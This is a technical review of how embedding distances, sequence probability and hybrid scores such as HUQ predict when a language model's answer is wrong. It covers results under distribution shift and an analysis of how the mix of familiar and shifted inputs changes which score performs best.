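Ren and colleagues averaged an answer's token embeddings and measured one distance for that average. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured a distance for each token and then averaged the distances. Their method can distinguish the two texts in the AP-OOD example, which have identical average embeddings. The first text has tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second has tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the tokens of good answers are centred at (0, 0), with variance 1 in each direction and a correlation of 0.8, each token of the first text has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.1, and each token of the second has 10.

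The full method has six steps:

1. Let the model answer the training prompts and grade the answers. For short answers, exam questions and mathematics, a good answer is one that matches the reference exactly. For other tasks, it is one with an AlignScore above 0.3. (AlignScore is a trained model that estimates, from 0 to 1, how well one text supports another.)
2. Split the graded answers into two parts. From the first part, take the tokens of the good answers and compute their centre $\mu_l$ and covariance $\Sigma_l$ at every layer $l$ of the network.
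3. For each answer in the second part, compute the average distance of its $T$ tokens at every layer:

$$d_l(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big(h_l(t_i)-\mu_l\big)^\top \Sigma_l^{-1}\big(h_l(t_i)-\mu_l\big)$$

4. Compress these distances to ten numbers with principal component analysis, because distances at different layers are often highly correlated and a regression on all of them would overfit.
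5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the grade from the ten numbers.
6. Recompute the centres and covariances from the good answers in both parts.

Here $h_l(t_i)$ is the embedding of token $t_i$ at layer $l$. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each answer initially has 32 distances, one per layer. A relative version subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, fitted to the tokens the model generates when prompted with general text.

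The score is a grade predicted by the regression. If wrong answers lay closer to the centre at some layer, the regression could learn that too. This makes the score more flexible than a plain distance, but also more dependent on the prompts the operator chose.

### Two ways to add sequence probability

One hybrid adds sequence probability to the regression as an eleventh input. The other uses HUQ to merge the ranks of the predicted grade and sequence probability. HUQ applies the same rule as it does for classifiers, but its "familiar" region now contains the answers for which the regression predicts a good grade. Within that region, answers are ranked by sequence probability alone.

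The two hybrids treat long answers very differently. A 50-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.005 if every token has probability 0.9, and 0.00001 if every token has probability 0.8. Both values are so close to zero that they barely differ as inputs to a linear regression, but they could be far apart in a ranking of long answers. On Llama, adding sequence probability to the regression on distances indeed made little difference where answers were long. It changed PRR by 0.02 or less on news summaries and medical questions, but raised it by 0.31 on TriviaQA's short answers and on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

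### Results on eleven datasets

Averaging the embeddings before measuring distance works badly in these models. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that the plain distance, the relative distance and robust density estimation mostly had a PRR near or below zero, so abstaining at random would have done about as well. The exception was GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, but sequence probability did better there too.

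Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, which compared 46 scores on four datasets using three older models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The plain and relative Mahalanobis distances were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. They suggest the distances did poorly because the model generates its false answers itself, so those answers needn't look unusual in its embedding.

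Measuring distances token by token worked better on almost every dataset, especially in the middle layers. Restricting the reference set to good answers, rather than using all answers, raised PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA and MedQUAD, a set of medical questions.

The table gives PRR for Llama 3.1 8B, with answers graded by exact accuracy on GSM8k and MMLU, and by AlignScore on the other datasets. All the distances are relative.

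| Dataset | Sequence probability | Distances only | Regression hybrid | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (summaries) | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| SamSum (summaries) | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| CNN and Daily Mail (summaries) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| PubMedQA | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| MedQUAD | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| GSM8k | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
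| CoQA | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| MMLU | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Vazhentsev and colleagues ranked 14 scores on these datasets, counting five datasets twice because they graded their answers in two ways. The regression hybrid had the best average rank (2.94), followed by HUQ (3.44), while sequence probability averaged 7.81. The same two hybrids also led with Gemma 2 9B.

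A hybrid can outscore other methods without gaining from the combination, though. In the table, the regression hybrid beats the better of its two parts on only six of the eleven datasets, and HUQ on only five. On the medical questions, nearly all of the improvement over sequence probability comes from the distances. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, both hybrids lose to sequence probability, and perplexity beats all three, at 0.24. The two signals complement each other most clearly on MMLU, where neither part scores above 0.50 but the regression hybrid reaches 0.82.

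The hybrids also had the advantage of using 2,000 to 5,000 graded answers for most datasets, while sequence probability and the sampling methods need none. With 200 to 500, the hybrids did only slightly worse on most datasets.

The combination also works for individual claims in a longer text. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this with Mistral 7B, using claim-conditioned probability as the confidence score. This score is based on whether the model's alternative tokens would have changed the claim's meaning. Alone, it detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.716, and the distance regression reached 0.647. Combining the two with HUQ raised the AUROC to 0.750.

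### What the scores cost

Many abstention methods for language models generate several answers to the same prompt and measure how much they disagree. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely the model spreads its probability over the groups. Vazhentsev and colleagues generated five extra answers per prompt and timed each method against ordinary generation with Llama 3.1 8B.

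| Score | Added running time |
|---|---|
| HUQ with token distances | 5.3% |
| Regression hybrid | 7.6% |
| Word overlap between samples | 315% |
| Semantic entropy | 350% |
| SAR, which weights tokens and samples by relevance | 700% |

The distance hybrids add little computation because the model already computes the embeddings while it writes the answer. But these figures exclude the work of generating and grading the training answers, which an operator may have to repeat for each model and task.

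### A dataset left out of training

An operator can't collect graded examples of every kind of question users will ask, so Vazhentsev and colleagues tested on each of five datasets after training on 400 examples from each of the others. HUQ had the best average rank (1.71), ahead of sequence probability (2.29) and the regression hybrid (3.00).

HUQ's lead comes mostly from two datasets. On MMLU, its PRR was 0.77, compared with 0.41 for sequence probability, and on SciQ it was 0.64, compared with 0.58. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other, except that HUQ was 0.04 behind when SamSum summaries were graded by word overlap. The MMLU result is odd, because HUQ's PRR fell to 0.61 when its training data included MMLU examples. HUQ's fitting or tuning may be quite unstable on that dataset.

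The regression hybrid's performance dropped more when the data changed. On TruthfulQA, its PRR fell from 0.35 to 0.12, below sequence probability's 0.28. Its coefficients describe how distances related to grades in the training datasets, and that relation may not hold in a new dataset.

### Five degrees of shift

Leaving out one dataset is a mild test, because the remaining ones include similar tasks. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes, small models that predict from a language model's internal state whether its answer is good. They used five kinds of training data, always with 1,800 examples, and kept the test questions the same.

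The table gives average PRR for Llama 3.1 8B on three short-answer datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA), whose reference answers are about two words long. Sequence probability needs no training, so its score never changes. The hidden-state probe is a small neural network that takes as input the average embedding of the answer's tokens at the middle layer.

| Training data | Sequence probability | Hidden-state probe | Regression hybrid | HUQ, plain distance | HUQ, relative distance |
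|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Nine other datasets, several tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| One other question-answering dataset | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Three summarisation datasets | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

All the hybrids shown beat sequence probability when the training and test data come from the same dataset. Under shift, only HUQ with the plain distance does, and only in the mildest setting. There it scores 0.59, a lead of 0.02, when Stacey and colleagues grade the answers with AlignScore, but it trails when they use exact match (0.66 against 0.69) or word overlap (0.60 against 0.63). With Gemma 2 9B, where sequence probability scores 0.64, none of these hybrids beats it under any shift.

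HUQ can fall this far because it chooses its settings on data like its training data. In the third row, that is MedQUAD, whose answers are long. Distances were a much better guide than sequence probability on MedQUAD (0.56 against 0.36 in the table of Llama's results by dataset), so tuning on it would favour them. The test questions have two-word answers, for which sequence probability is the better guide. One of HUQ's settings ignores the distances and ranks answers by sequence probability alone, and it would have scored 0.57 in every row. On classifiers, tuning protected HUQ from a bad density score, but that protection is lost when the validation data resemble a different task from the test data.

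Stacey and colleagues also examined why the probes fail by projecting the embeddings onto the two directions that best predicted the grade in the training data. Good and bad answers were partly separate when the training data came from the same dataset, but overlapped almost completely when it came from other tasks. A new linear probe could still separate them if it was trained on examples from the test dataset. The embeddings therefore still contain the information, but the directions that carry it differ between datasets.

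Some design choices that make little difference on familiar data matter under shift, such as which layer a hidden-state probe uses. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, a probe on the last layer had a PRR of 0.52 on familiar data, compared with 0.58 for the middle layer. Under shift, the last layer averaged 0.06 and the middle layer 0.27.

This partly explains why earlier papers disagree about whether trained scores still work after a shift in the data. Stacey and colleagues surveyed that literature and found no two works that tested on the same combination of unfamiliar datasets. Vazhentsev and colleagues' test corresponds to the second row of the table, where HUQ and sequence probability score similarly in both studies.

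### Long answers

Sequence probability is not a safe choice for longer outputs. Stacey and colleagues averaged results over PubMedQA and two sets of news summaries, where a typical answer has about 40 words. Sequence probability, which penalises length, had a PRR of −0.01 with Llama and −0.10 with Gemma.

With training data from the same dataset, the hidden-state probe scored 0.32 with both models, and most of the distance hybrids scored between 0.16 and 0.21. Under distribution shift, no score exceeded 0.12 with either model, so none of these methods is a good option for filtering long answers to unfamiliar questions.

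Part of the problem may be the grading. Stacey and colleagues graded the answers with GPT-5 as well as AlignScore. On PubMedQA, a Llama probe trained and tested on GPT-5's grades had a PRR of 0.69 with familiar data and 0.46 after training on summarisation. With AlignScore's grades, the figures were 0.39 and 0.19. A probe trained on GPT-5's grades but tested on AlignScore's did slightly worse than chance on familiar data (−0.08), so the two graders must rate long answers quite differently.

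One of the researchers also compared pairs of answers by hand without seeing the automatic grades. AlignScore's agreement with these judgements was 0.84 on TriviaQA but only 0.32 on XSum summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. With 50 pairs per dataset, the XSum figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.56. Near-zero results on long answers are therefore weaker evidence about the abstention scores than near-zero results on short answers would be.

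### Using distance to decide when to trust a probe

Stacey and colleagues built Hybrid Back-Off to avoid the collapse on short answers. It combines the ranks of a supervised score, the hidden-state probe, and an unsupervised score, sequence probability, using distance only to set their weights. The probe's weight falls from one half at the centre of the training data to zero at the median distance and beyond.

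If test answers are spread like the training answers, the probe's average weight is only one eighth, but that is enough to help on familiar short answers. With Llama, Hybrid Back-Off scored 0.66, compared with 0.63 for the probe and 0.57 for sequence probability. When Stacey and colleagues left out one dataset, it scored 0.61. In the three settings with larger shifts, it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability, presumably because nearly all the test answers lay beyond the median distance, where the probe has no weight.

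Hybrid Back-Off therefore avoids the losses under large shifts but gains nothing there. It doesn't always gain under small shifts either. With Gemma, it was slightly better than sequence probability on familiar data (0.67 against 0.64) and slightly worse with one dataset left out (0.61 against 0.64).

The method also assumes that sequence probability is reliable, which makes it a poor choice for long answers. Even with familiar training data, it scored 0.20 on long answers with Llama and 0.03 with Gemma, while the probe alone scored 0.32 with both. Stacey and colleagues tested nine scores that need no training and could serve as a fallback, but none worked well on long answers, where the best averaged about 0.10.

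Stacey and colleagues chose the weights by comparing two versions on SciQ, one of the three short-answer datasets. This probably had little effect on the result, since without SciQ, Hybrid Back-Off still scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.59 with one dataset left out. Their method also ranks each answer within the whole test set, which a live system can't do, so an operator would need to rank new answers against a fixed reference set, as with HUQ.

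### Questions with several right answers

Sequence probability worked well on short questions with one right answer, but many real questions aren't like that. To test this, *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses 539 sets of three related questions written for the study. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second has several, any of which is acceptable, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out something essential, so the only correct response is to ask what the user means.

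They tested 16 abstention scores on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. All 16 had a lower PRR when the questions had several right answers or when the test included ambiguous questions. The table shows the PRRs of three scores, averaged over the models. These leave out abstention rates above 75%, so they aren't directly comparable with the PRRs above.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
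|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic density, which combines probability with agreement between samples | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Questions with several correct answers and ambiguous questions cause opposite errors. If a question has four equally good answers and the model has learned them all, it may give each a probability of 0.25, which looks the same as a guess among four candidates. The uncertainty score is then too high, which can make the model abstain unnecessarily. The models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. They picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so the uncertainty scores were too low to flag the ambiguity.

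Combining probability with agreement between samples doesn't fix either error, because both signals fail on the same questions. When a question has several good answers, each one is less probable and the samples agree less. When the model settles on one arbitrary interpretation of a question, both signals rise. A hybrid can help only if its second signal fails on different questions from the first.

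Goloburda and colleagues didn't test embedding distance. It might help when a question has several different correct answers, since these could all lie close to the model's past correct answers. It seems less promising for ambiguous questions, where a fluent answer to the wrong interpretation could look much like a correct one.

### Larger and newer models

Vazhentsev and Stacey tested token-level hybrids only on models of up to 9 billion parameters. The best evidence on a larger model comes from agents that operate a computer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave models a screenshot and an instruction and had them choose where to click. They tested 27 scores on four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They used 20% of each dataset to fit the scores and the rest to test them.

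The table gives the error AUROC for the 72-billion-parameter model, using the best score of each type on each dataset.

| Dataset | Token probabilities | Distances and hidden-state probes |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| OSWorld-G | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| UI-Vision | 0.78 | 0.83 |

The model's internal state is therefore still informative at this size. On ScreenSpot-Pro, moving from the 7-billion to the 72-billion version changed the average AUROC of these scores by less than 0.02. But this performance comes mostly from trained probes. The relative Mahalanobis distance was the best score of its type in only 2 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Kumar and colleagues fitted and tested each score on the same dataset, which is the easy case in the results on short answers. Their hybrids combined probability with agreement between samples rather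 than with distance.

A strong probe may also add little to what the operator already knows from the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first predicted errors using only information available outside the network: the prompt, the answer's text and length, its token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated samples. Then they added a prediction from the hidden states and recorded the change in AUROC.

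When the models had to recall the catalogue numbers of software weaknesses and attack techniques, the hidden states added 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. There was almost no room for improvement, because for Qwen the catalogue number in the answer alone detected invented entries with an AUROC of 0.98. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain shrank to 0.039 when the first prediction also used the full text of the response. This is a much harder test than adding distance to sequence probability, since an operator who wants a score that uses little compute wouldn't generate repeated samples. But the drop in Llama's gain suggests that some of the hybrids' benefit comes from information also available in the output.

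For many of the most capable models, an outside operator can't use distance. Kumar and colleagues couldn't access hidden states or token probabilities through the interfaces of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they could use only eight scores based on the models' responses. Results from open models were little help in choosing among those eight. The correlation between the scores' rankings on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and on the closed models averaged 0.08, so anyone who wants a closed model to abstain has to test the available scores on that model.

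## How does the mix of test inputs decide which signal wins?

The abstention score that works best on one test set may not work best on another, even with the same model, because the sets contain different proportions of familiar and shifted inputs.

### A perfect detector of shift

A distance score could give every shifted input the same high value and every familiar input the same low value. It would then separate the two groups perfectly but carry no information about mistakes within either group.

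To find its error AUROC, draw one mistake and one correct answer at random. Let $a$ be the share of mistakes that fall on shifted inputs, and $b$ the share of correct answers that do. The score orders the pair correctly if the mistake is shifted and the correct answer is familiar, which has probability $a(1-b)$. If both come from the same group, the scores tie and the pair counts as half. In the remaining case the order is wrong. Adding these up gives

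$$\mathrm{AUROC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

Suppose the model errs on 10% of familiar inputs and 40% of shifted ones. Given 500 of each, it makes 50 mistakes on familiar inputs and 200 on shifted ones, so $a$ = 200/250 = 0.8. Of its 750 correct answers, 300 are on shifted inputs, so $b$ = 300/750 = 0.4 and the AUROC is 0.70.

Writing $s$ for the share of shifted inputs, $e_f$ and $e_s$ for the error rates on familiar and shifted inputs, and $E$ for the overall error rate, the same result becomes

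$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s(1-s)\,(e_s-e_f)}{2E(1-E)}$$

The factor $s(1-s)$ is zero when all the inputs come from one group, so even a perfect detector of shift is then useless for finding mistakes. The factor $e_s-e_f$ is zero when the shift doesn't change the error rate, and then the detector is useless at every mix. If the model does better on shifted inputs, as the English-French translator did on legal texts, the detector's AUROC drops below one half.

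If the model gets 10% of unshifted inputs and 40% of shifted inputs wrong, the AUROC is 0.50 with no shifted inputs, 0.62 when 10% are shifted, 0.70 at 50% and 0.56 at 90%. It peaks at 0.71 when 38% are shifted. If the model instead gets 90% of shifted inputs wrong, the AUROC at an even mix rises from 0.70 to 0.90.

The result is different when the shifted inputs belong to new classes, because every answer on them is wrong. No correct answers are shifted, so $b$ is zero and the AUROC keeps rising with the share of shifted inputs, from 0.76 at 10% to 0.95 at 50% and 0.99 at 90%. This kind of shift favours distance most, and Heng and Soh point out that earlier work on abstention under shift concentrated on it.

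### Adding a confidence score

If the model's confidence score is low for half of the mistakes and a fifth of the correct answers in both groups, its AUROC is 0.65 at every mix. This follows from the first formula, with 0.5 and 0.2 in place of $a$ and $b$.

The best combination of the two scores ranks inputs by their chance of error. If the model gets 10% of familiar inputs and 40% of shifted inputs wrong, the chance of error on a familiar input is about 6% when confidence is high and 22% when it is low, while on a shifted input it is about 29% when confidence is high and 63% when it is low.

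| Shifted share | Error rate on shifted inputs | Distance | Confidence | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Combining the two signals helps most when they are similar in quality, with a gain of about 0.07 over the better signal. When 90% of inputs are shifted, distance can only pick out the few familiar ones, so it adds about 0.03. When the model gets nearly all shifted inputs wrong, distance already finds most mistakes, so confidence adds little. When all inputs are familiar, combining the signals gains nothing, and a real distance score could make the results worse because it varies among familiar inputs and would disrupt the ranking by confidence.

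The best order is the same in every row with both groups, because each kind of input's chance of error doesn't depend on how common it is. The mix changes only how much the order helps. But real distance scores don't separate the groups perfectly, so the mix affects how likely a moderately distant input is to be shifted, and therefore which order is best.

The winner also depends on coverage. These are the expected mistakes among the answers to 1,000 posts, half of them shifted, with error rates of 10% and 40%:

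| Posts answered | Confidence | Distance | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86 | 50 | 50 |
| 800 | 159 | 170 | 138 |

Distance has the higher AUROC, but at 80% coverage it lets through more mistakes than confidence does. Once the model has answered all 500 familiar posts, distance doesn't help it choose which shifted posts to answer.

### Different kinds of mistakes

A signal may also catch some kinds of mistake much better than others. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers per question from four language models. They split the questions that a model always got wrong into those where it mostly repeated one wrong answer and those where its wrong answers varied. They then measured how well disagreement between the samples separated each kind of mistake from correct answers.

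On TriviaQA, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.51 for repeated mistakes and 0.96 for varied ones with the model LLaDA. With another model, Dream, the figures were 0.51 and 0.88. But 77% of LLaDA's mistakes were repeated, compared with 30% of Dream's, so the overall AUROC, weighted by these shares, is 0.61 for LLaDA and 0.77 for Dream.

The contrast between the two kinds of mistake is partly circular, because agreement both defines them and serves as the signal. Darshan and colleagues therefore repeated the test with measures of how much the full responses varied in wording and meaning. Varied mistakes were still easier to detect in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.08 to 0.29.

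The same arithmetic applies to confidence and distance. Confidence scores better on a test set full of ambiguous posts, and distance scores better on one full of confident mistakes on unfamiliar posts, even if neither signal has become better at detecting its own kind of error.

### Varying the mix in question answering

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested the effect of the mix directly. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and evaluated it on SQuAD mixed with one of five other datasets. The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of those in the other datasets. By the formula above, a perfect detector of shifted questions would have an error AUROC of 0.68 in an even mix of SQuAD and TriviaQA, and 0.81 in an even mix of SQuAD and SearchQA, the hardest of the five.

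Their combined score came from a random forest, a set of decision trees that predicts whether the model's answer is right. The forest was trained on questions from SQuAD and a second dataset, then tested on a mix of SQuAD and a third. Its inputs were the model's five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They didn't include embedding distance, but passage length roughly indicates which dataset a question comes from, because it differs greatly between the datasets.

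| Score, even mix | AURC | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 20.5% | 48% |
| Random forest | 18.5% | 56% |
| Random forest without passage length | 19.8% | 52% |
| Detector of shifted questions | 24.2% | 38% |
| Perfect ordering | 9.6% | 75% |

Passage length accounted for nearly two thirds of the forest's improvement in AURC. But a forest given the same inputs and trained only to recognise shifted questions did worse than the model's own probability, because it abstained on too many shifted questions that the model would have answered correctly.

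Kamath and colleagues then varied the share of SQuAD questions from none to all in both the forest's training data and the test. The forest's advantage was close to zero at both ends and large in between, as in the calculation. Because both mixes changed together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the test mix.

The model's overconfidence on shifted questions explains the pattern. When the model gave its answer a probability of about 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on shifted questions. Overconfidence does little harm within one dataset, because abstention depends on the order of the scores, not their size. In a mixed set, however, a single threshold accepts too many shifted questions. At 80% accuracy, shifted questions made up 38% of those answered using the model's probability, compared with 32% using the forest.

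Later experiments on text have mostly kept the mix fixed. In one, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) mixes texts from a toxicity classifier's own domain with shifted texts from ToxiGen. The abstention score, DICE, uses the classifier's outputs after removing its less important weights. At 80% coverage, it withheld only 34% of the shifted texts, while random abstention would have withheld 20%.

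Confidence may also become less reliable as a shift becomes more severe, which the calculation ignores because it assumes a score of fixed quality. Rabanser corrupted images at five levels of severity and found that abstention by confidence fell further below a perfect ordering at each step up. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) proposes building distance into the model's output layer by replacing softmax with a function that also accounts for how similar an input is to correctly predicted training examples and how far it lies from the training data. With pre-trained language models, this function was more robust to shift than softmax.

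### HUQ's smaller gains on shifted test sets

In their 2023 analysis of HUQ, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that this hybrid score tended to help less when the test texts were easier to distinguish from the training texts. For each of their eight datasets, they trained a logistic regression to tell the two sets of texts apart by their ELECTRA embeddings. The rank correlation between the regression's performance and HUQ's improvement over its two parts was about −0.8. The results discussed so far suggest nearly the opposite, that a hybrid score should help most when the test data contain some shift.

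This is hard to interpret because F1, the measure they used for the regression, depends on the number of test texts. The table compares F1 with the share of test texts, calculated from the paper's sample sizes. The last column is HUQ's improvement with the Gaussian mixture density.

| Dataset | Test texts as a share of all texts | F1 | HUQ's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 9% | 0.00 | 11.0% |
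| SST-5 | 11% | 0.00 | 3.9% |
| ParaDetox | about 33% | 0.02 | 4.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 40% | 0.08 | 7.2% |
| ImplicitHate | about 50% | 0.66 | 0.02% |
| Jigsaw | about 50% | 0.69 | 1.8% |
| Amazon | 59% | 0.75 | 0.3% |
| Twitter | not stated | 0.35 | 1.9% |

A regression that learned nothing and labelled every text "test" would get an F1 of 0.74 on Amazon and 0.67 on a dataset with equal numbers of training and test texts. If test texts were a small minority, it would label every text "training" and get an F1 of zero. These scores almost exactly match the published values, assuming the regression used the same samples as the main experiments. The published F1 scores therefore seem to reflect mainly sample sizes, and their correlation with HUQ's improvement is weak evidence about shift. Reporting the regression's AUROC would have avoided this problem.

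Two-dimensional maps of the embeddings give some other evidence of shift. The training texts cover all of the ParaDetox and ToxiGen test sets but only parts of the ImplicitHate and Twitter ones. The Twitter test set differs from the training texts by design, because it consists of tweets on which annotators disagreed.

Vazhentsev and colleagues say the improvements are small because mistakes in shifted datasets come mainly from unfamiliar inputs, which density scores already handle well. This matches the last row of the AUROC table, where distance alone reached 0.90 and the combination 0.93. If the explanation is right, density scores should beat softmax uncertainty on the datasets with high F1 scores.

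Their own results show the reverse. With ELECTRA, softmax had a lower AURC than Mahalanobis distance on Twitter, ImplicitHate and Amazon, although the difference on ImplicitHate was small compared with the variation between training runs. The next table counts all the comparisons across HUQ's three density scores.

| Datasets | Density better, ELECTRA | Density better, BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Low F1: ToxiGen, SST-5, ParaDetox, 20 Newsgroups | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
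| Higher F1: Twitter, ImplicitHate, Jigsaw, Amazon | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

HUQ therefore gained little on the second group of datasets mostly because density was the weaker signal there. Vazhentsev and colleagues explain density's poor results on Twitter and Amazon better elsewhere in the paper, where they say most of the mistakes probably come from ambiguity. Tweets that annotators disagree on are likely to lie near a boundary between classes, where softmax uncertainty is informative. Amazon reviews change gradually from very negative to very positive in the embedding space, so a classifier can easily confuse four stars with five on an ordinary review.

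Shift doesn't necessarily cause mistakes, since a review can use unfamiliar words and still make its rating obvious. If new reviews are no harder than old ones, the formula gives distance an AUROC of 0.50 at every mix. Distance also does little to separate the texts if nearly the whole test set differs from the training data in the same way. The published results don't show which case applies, because they don't give separate error rates for near and far texts.

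### Why distance helps with summaries

Ren and colleagues found that, for generators, adding distance to perplexity helped mainly when the test mixed familiar and shifted text. The HUQ results are compatible with this finding because the tests differed in how much harder the shifted inputs were and in whether the researchers pooled them with familiar ones.

| Test | Quality on shifted and familiar inputs | Pooled? | Result |
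|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, Vazhentsev and colleagues | Not reported separately | No, one test set | Softmax far better than distance, no gain from HUQ |
| Summaries, Ren and colleagues | Average rating 0.38–0.62, against 0.70 | Yes, four equal sources | Distance better than perplexity, large gain over perplexity from combining |
| Question answering, Kamath and colleagues | Accuracy 18–48%, against 81% | Yes, two equal sources | Gain from combining, which vanishes without a mix |
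| Translation under domain shift, Darrin and colleagues | BLEU 43.3, against 46.9 | Yes | Filtering by distance slightly lowers quality |

The translation result shows that pooling isn't enough. The shift must also make the outputs clearly worse, as it did when the summariser received chats.

The kind of shift matters because it affects both the error rate and what counts as a mistake. In tests with new image classes, every answer on a shifted input counts as wrong, but a better detector of shift can still be worse for abstention. Xia and Bouganis compared top-class probability with the energy score on photographs of plants from classes the model didn't know. The energy score separated these from familiar photographs better because it gave misclassified familiar photographs scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. This helps to detect shift but makes abstention worse.

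### What a pooled result can hide

As the translations from ten sources showed, a good result on pooled data can come entirely from telling the groups apart. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled AUROC into two parts:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Each pair contains one mistake and one correct answer, and $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both come from the same group. In the even mix with error rates of 10% and 40%, $\lambda$ is 0.44. The perfect detector of shift scores 0.50 within groups and 0.86 between them, which gives the pooled value of 0.70.

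Bulut uses the split to study claims that a language model's hidden states can predict early whether its reasoning will succeed. Each group is one mathematics problem that the model attempted many times. A reconstruction of a published probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens of reasoning, but only 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. The probe had apparently learned which problems were hard. On 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a score based only on the success rate of other attempts at the same problem had an AUROC of 0.873.

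Which benchmark a question comes from can have a similar effect. In *HalluPrism* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, the source dataset alone predicted the type of failure with an AUROC of 0.976, because each dataset concentrates on a different type.

An operator who receives only one kind of input gets the within-group figure, so researchers should report it alongside the pooled one.

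### Estimating the mix in use

Xia and Bouganis found that the relative performance of abstention scores changed with the share of shifted inputs, so the score that performs best on an even mix may be the wrong choice for a system where shifted inputs are rare. An operator usually doesn't know this share in advance and can't control it.

Narasimhan and colleagues describe a way to estimate the share of familiar inputs from unlabelled inputs recorded in use. They train a classifier to tell recorded inputs from training inputs, then use its output to estimate how common each input is in the recording relative to the training data. If 70% of the recorded posts are familiar, a kind of post that occurs only among familiar ones will be 0.7 times as common in the recording as in training. Averaging this ratio over a set of such posts gives an estimate of the familiar share.

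The method needs a kind of post that never appears among the shifted ones, and it fails if the familiar posts have changed. A platform could check the estimate by having moderators sort a random sample of recent posts into familiar and shifted. If they also mark the classifier's mistakes in that sample, the platform can reweight the two groups to recalculate each score's error AUROC for any mix it expects. In the example with error rates of 10% and 40%, a fall in the shifted share from 50% to 10% would make confidence the better single signal.

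## How should the weight between the signals be set?

In a weighted rank sum, $\alpha$ is the share of the weight given to softmax uncertainty. A badly chosen $\alpha$ can make the sum worse than distance alone, as the ten-input example showed. Researchers have set $\alpha$ in five main ways, and the table shows what labelled data each needs.

| Method | Labelled data needed to set the weight | Example |
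|---|---|---|
| Equal ranks | None | The rank sum of Ren and colleagues |
| Matched scales | None | The sums of Heng and Soh |
| Grid search | Answers marked right or wrong, on inputs outside the training data | HUQ |
| Regression or another trained model | Graded answers, preferably on shifted inputs too | The random forest of Kamath and colleagues |
| A weight that varies with the input | None for SIRC, marked answers for HUQ-2 | SIRC, HUQ-2 |

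### Weights that need no labels

Adding the two ranks with equal weight is reasonable if both signals are equally good. This assumption is crude, but it worked well in the experiments of Ren and colleagues. The rank sum did about as well as a regression, even though the regression could also use a second distance and graded examples, which apparently came from the same sources as the test.

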